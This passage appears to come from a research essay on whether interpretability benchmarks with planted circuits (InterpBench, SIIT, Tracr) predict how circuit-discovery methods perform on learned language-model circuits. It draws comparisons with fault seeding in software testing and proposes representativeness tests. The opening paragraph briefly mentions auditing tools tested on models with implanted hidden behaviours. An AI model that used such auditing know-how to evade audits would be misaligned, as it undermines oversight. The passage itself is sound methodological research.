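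A developer who tested these tools only on the easiest models would conclude that they help, but would reach the opposite conclusion from the hardest models alone. Nobody knows which models are the better guide to behaviours that arise without being implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways. They also warn that all 56 models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviours emerge more diffusely.

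### What the software studies suggest

Nobody has tested whether the findings about seeded faults also hold for circuits, so applying them here is a matter of inference.

The studies give no reason to expect planted circuits to be consistently easier or harder to find than learned ones. The hand-seeded faults in the Siemens programs were harder to detect than mutants, while LAVA's injected bugs were in code that fuzzers reached unusually easily. The large effects of their nodes could make planted circuits easier for ACDC to find, while their flat slopes could make them harder for plain EAP. An error-seeding estimate corrects for a difference in difficulty with a single ratio between two detection rates, but circuit discovery would need a separate ratio for each method, and perhaps for each kind of circuit.

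Nobody can tell from a score that the benchmark also lacks a whole kind of mechanism. No suitable mutation rule existed for nearly a fifth of the Java faults that Just and colleagues studied, so a test suite could detect every mutant and still miss such faults. Similarly, the planted IOI circuit has no counterpart to GPT-2's negative name movers, so a search that misses those heads in GPT-2 would lose no recall on the planted circuit. Without a record of learned mechanisms, nobody can estimate how many kinds are missing.

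Tools can become tuned to the planting process, as fuzzers did when they copied LAVA's constants. For example, a rule could keep every edge whose message changes between the clean and corrupted prompts, without checking whether the change affects the answer. In an ideal SIIT network, spare components produce the same output on every prompt, so the rule would correctly reject every edge leaving them. But in a language model, almost every component's output changes with the prompt, so the rule would return nearly the whole network.

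GCL receives each edge's clean and corrupted messages, so it could learn this shortcut. Its inputs also include the gradients needed to calculate something like an EAP score, so its high AUROC doesn't show that it learned the shortcut. A benchmark could include the shortcut as a baseline. If the shortcut scored nearly as well as a sophisticated method, the benchmark's scores would mostly measure how quiet the spare components are.

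Methods may rank the same on planted and learned circuits even if their absolute scores differ. This would happen if planting made circuits easier to find by the same amount for every method. That is most plausible for close variants of one method, such as two versions of EAP-IG, and less plausible for EAP and ACDC, since only EAP depends on gradients. The test-ordering technique that ranked first on mutants ranked last on real faults, so even a method that clearly ranks first on planted circuits may not do so on learned ones.

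### Can networks with known answers settle the question?

Interpretability researchers have debated how much tests on networks with known mechanisms can prove. A similar proposal in neuroscience was to test methods on a microprocessor, whose workings people understand completely. Supporters argue that such tests replace many possible doubts about a method with the more manageable problem of building a realistic enough test subject. Researchers could then keep improving both the test subjects and the methods.

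The main objection is that researchers can't be sure a realistically trained network learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to use a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic. A higher score on InterpBench is therefore less conclusive than a higher score on an exam for language models, where answering the questions is close to the ability people want to measure. On this view, benchmarks with known answers are worth building, but they can't replace ordinary scientific checks.

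The objection is convincing for any single benchmark. But how realistic a planted circuit is for a particular method is partly an empirical question, which researchers could test in several ways.

### Tests of representativeness

The simplest test is to train two networks with the same architecture on the same task, one naturally and one with SIIT, and run every discovery method on both. Researchers couldn't compare recall, because the naturally trained network's circuit would be unknown. They could compare properties that can be measured without knowing the circuit, such as the sizes of node effects, the number of edges a faithful circuit needs, and how much the returned circuit varies between runs. They could also count how often ablating two nodes together hurts performance more than their separate effects would predict, which would show whether planting had removed backup. Both networks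 should have the benchmark's spare heads, which the networks in the published realism tests lacked.

Researchers can also check whether methods rank in the same order on planted and learned circuits. Mueller and colleagues ran seven methods on IOI in all four of their language models and in the planted network, so readers can calculate the rank correlation between the planted network and each language model from the published scores.

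| Language model | Rank correlation with the planted network |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 |

The rankings from different language models match each other much more closely, with correlations of at least 0.93. For these methods, the ranking on one language model would have predicted the ranking on another better than the planted network did. With only seven methods, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level (one-sided), so the planted network's correlations don't establish that it predicted the rankings at all.

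Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though, because the planted network was scored on a different measure from the language models. Calculating faithfulness on the planted network too, as Tan and colleagues did on theirs, would show how much of the gap is due to scoring. A larger study would also need more planted networks and a wider range of methods, since four of the seven methods are versions of EAP.

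Planting circuits in several ways would show whether a result depends on the planting process. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both the Tracr and SIIT versions of their tasks. ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr version in all but five cases, so the same program was usually no easier to find after SIIT, and often harder. The extra heads in the SIIT networks may explain some of the difference. If two methods ranked in opposite orders on Tracr and SIIT, there would be little reason to trust either ranking on a learned circuit.

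Most current work depends on SIIT. Tan et al., Mueller et al. and Khan et al. all used InterpBench's networks or its method of planting circuits. If SIIT leaves misleading artifacts in networks, these studies could all share the resulting error, and agreement between them wouldn't expose it.

Methods that learn from planted circuits need a stricter test. Tan and colleagues grouped networks whose programs had the same template, structure or behaviour, or whose circuits had the same shape, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This makes it harder for GCL to succeed by memorizing a circuit. But SIIT produced the networks in both sets, so GCL could still rely on any trace that SIIT leaves. A better test would train GCL on SIIT networks and test it on networks whose circuits were planted in another way. Tracr networks could serve, but GCL might fail on them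 just because most of their weights are zero, so a fair test would need more than one other planting method.

Researchers could copy circuits from learned networks that they understand unusually well, much as Magma puts real bugs back into programs. They would write the learned mechanism as a high-level model, train a new network to follow it, and compare how well each circuit-discovery method does on the original and the copy. Small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition are good candidates because relatively few algorithms can solve these tasks.

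The planted IOI network is a rough copy of the learned IOI circuit, but it reduces 26 heads to three steps. A closer copy would include the heads that lower the right answer's score and the backup heads that take over when other parts fail, but it would still contain only what researchers had found in the original. If a method did worse on the original than on the copy, the cause could be an unrealistic copy or a part of the original circuit that nobody had noticed.
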